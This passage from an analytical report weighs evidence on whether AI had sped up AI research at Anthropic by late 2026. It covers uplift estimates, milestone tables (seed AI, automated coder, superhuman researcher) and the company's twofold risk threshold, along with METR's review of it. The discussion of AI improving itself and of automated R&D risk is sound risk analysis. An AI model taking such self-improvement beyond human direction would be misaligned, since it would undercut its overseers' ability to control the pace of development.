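| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 |
| 1.8 times (80% of a doubling) | 2.6 times | 6.8 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 |

A tenfold uplift is also hard to reconcile with Kwa's formula. If researchers produced eight times as much code and nothing else changed, the uplift would be 2.83. To reach 10, AI would also have to make researchers 12.5 times as productive at everything else they do, including choosing and interpreting experiments, which Anthropic described in June as the human part of the job. Code output had probably risen further by October, and newer models may help more with judgement. But even if code output had doubled again, researchers would have to be more than six times as productive at their other work.

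The staff reports are weak support. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) in the spring estimated that the value of their work had increased by 1.4 to 2 times, although they thought they were working 3 times as fast. Kwa recalls an earlier METR trial in which developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. OpenAI staff said how much headcount they would trade for agents, and their answers implied an uplift of at most 1.67. The questions and models differed, but a gap between 1.67 and 12 at two leading companies suggests that at least one of these numbers doesn't measure what it seems to.

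Experiment compute is another possible explanation. Cotra's calculation attributes to labour any acceleration caused by faster growth in the chips available for experiments. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle this, and Tadepalli thinks more experiment compute probably explains some of the acceleration. But researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* mostly named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. If they are right, extra labour helps less than Cotra assumes, and labour alone would need an uplift well above ten to cause a doubling.

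She first reasons, correctly, that the uplift to researchers must be larger than the uplift to overall progress. An estimate of 3 to 7 fits METR's central findings about as well as 10 does, and it conflicts less with the figures on code. In April, Redwood Research thought that even a true fourfold uplift was very unlikely.

### The milestones one by one

These verdicts are for Anthropic, where the evidence is best.

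| Milestone | Most relevant evidence | Reached by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine | AI can't yet do the most important parts of training alone | No |
| Seed AI | Claude rewrites training code but doesn't understand its own weights | Arguably for code, not for weights |
| Crossover, all progress | AI's share is about 40% | Probably not |
| Crossover, software only | AI's share is about half | Too close to call |
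| Transformative AI, by economic growth | No tenfold rise in the growth rate | No |
| Transformative AI, by Cotra's 2022 bar | AI writes most code, people choose the problems | Depends on what "most tasks" means |
| Full automation of AI research | AI can't yet do the most important parts of training alone | No |
| Automated AI researcher | People still set research directions | No |
| Superhuman coder | No public figures on the speed and number of agents | Probably not |
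| Automated coder | No public test of AI coding without engineers | Unknown |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Models usually lose to a researcher's good decisions | Almost certainly not |
| Anthropic's twofold threshold | Index growth of 1.9 times, interval 1.5 to 2.8 | Disputed |

**Seed AI.** Claude can read a training program, see why it is slow and rewrite it. This is close to what Yudkowsky asked for in 1999, but it doesn't change Claude's own weights. LessWrong's version requires the AI to improve itself without human intervention, and Anthropic had not reached that milestone. The company wrote in June that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor autonomously.

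**Crossover.** If the old pace of progress is 1, the new pace is 2. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, it adds 0.8, which is 40 per cent of the new pace. People and everything else supply the other 60 per cent, so on this accounting AI was not yet the main source of Anthropic's progress.

The uncertainty is large enough to change the answer. With METR's figure of 1.4, AI's share would be 23 per cent, and with a figure of 3 it would be 53 per cent. The calculation also assumes that people would still progress at the old rate without AI. If ideas have become harder to find and people alone would now manage only 0.8 of that rate, AI's share of the doubled pace is already half.

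AI's share also depends on which kind of progress is counted, because AI's 0.8 is all software, while part of the total comes from larger training runs. If software normally supplies between half and two thirds of progress, AI's share of current software progress is between 48 and 53 per cent. The Shapley method, which credits joint work to both sides, gives AI only about 20 per cent of overall progress if AI could achieve almost nothing alone. Bostrom's phrase "mainly driven" doesn't specify which of these measures to use.

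**Transformative AI.** The economic definition is the one AI most clearly had not met, since the world economy was not growing ten times as fast. AI companies were growing quickly. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the combined revenue growth of several leading ones at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. But their sales were a tiny fraction of world output. Nobody has estimated how much faster the economy would grow if every business that could profit from Claude used it, and it is not yet possible to tell whether AI meets Karnofsky's rough definition.

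Cotra's 2022 bar is harder to apply because the result depends on how tasks are weighted. AI had plausibly automated most AI research and engineering tasks if they are counted equally or weighted by the hours they used to take, but not if they are weighted by how much the outcome depends on them.

**Full automation.** An AI that handled the whole development cycle would, by definition, make major contributions without help. METR's finding rules that out for October 2026 but is less informative about how far away the milestone is. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories regularly report how much of their AI research AI performs, and gave a snapshot of the company's own share. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd from Anthropic's internal data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes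 close to full automation by the end of that year. Going from leading most projects to needing no people may not follow the same curve, since the last tasks could be the hardest.

Davidson's 20 per cent milestone covers all cognitive work in the economy, so METR's work inside one laboratory can't show whether AI has reached it.

**Coding.** An automated coder has to match the output of all of a company's engineers working without AI. Claude's 80 per cent share of merged code doesn't show this, because engineers directed and reviewed that work. To test it, a company would have to let agents build something substantial alone and estimate what its engineers would have built without AI in the same time. No company has published such a comparison.

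The forecasters use coding uplift as a substitute, and Kokotajlo expected an automated coder to arrive when it reached about 20. Kwa's figure of 2.5 is far below that. Cotra's figure of 10 is much closer, since at Kokotajlo's doubling time uplift would grow from 10 to 20 in five months. Both figures cover all of a researcher's work, so the uplift for coding alone could be higher than either. An automated coder in late 2026 therefore seems unlikely, but the public evidence doesn't rule it out.

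Anthropic hasn't published the number and speed of its agents, which would show whether it has a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected such an AI to make software progress five times as fast. METR's central estimate corresponds to about three times as fast at most, which is some evidence that a superhuman coder had not arrived.

**The superhuman AI researcher.** Under the November 2026 definition, Anthropic would have reached this milestone only if it preferred its AI alone to a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. It could hardly prefer that while its AI could not do the most important parts of training by itself. The test of next steps gives the same result, at least for the models of early 2026. The superintelligent AI researcher was further off, since it has to be far better than the superhuman one.

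There is less public evidence about OpenAI. It announced in September that it had met its goal of building an AI research intern, but that goal allows for human direction, so meeting it doesn't imply any of the harder milestones above. METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't apply to OpenAI, which has different models, staff and chip supply.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

The threshold is an observed or expected pace of research twice as fast as any Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

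Anthropic's estimate in the private version was closer to the threshold, with a central value just below 2, by Brinsa's account. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

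METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with both Cotra's view that Anthropic had crossed the threshold and Anthropic's own view that it might do so imminently. More data would narrow the interval, but part of the disagreement is about the policy's wording. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If progress was faster during part of that period, the multiple would be lower. The index also covers well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely it tracks ability in general. The word "expected" is also hard to apply, because a company that believes it will soon reach double the old pace could be said to expect it already.

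Anthropic had commercial reasons to want either answer. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was urging the industry to slow down. Rapid progress might attract investors, but crossing the threshold could oblige the company to delay development. METR suggested that Anthropic would have told readers more in August by describing the speed-up as roughly twofold instead of less than twofold.
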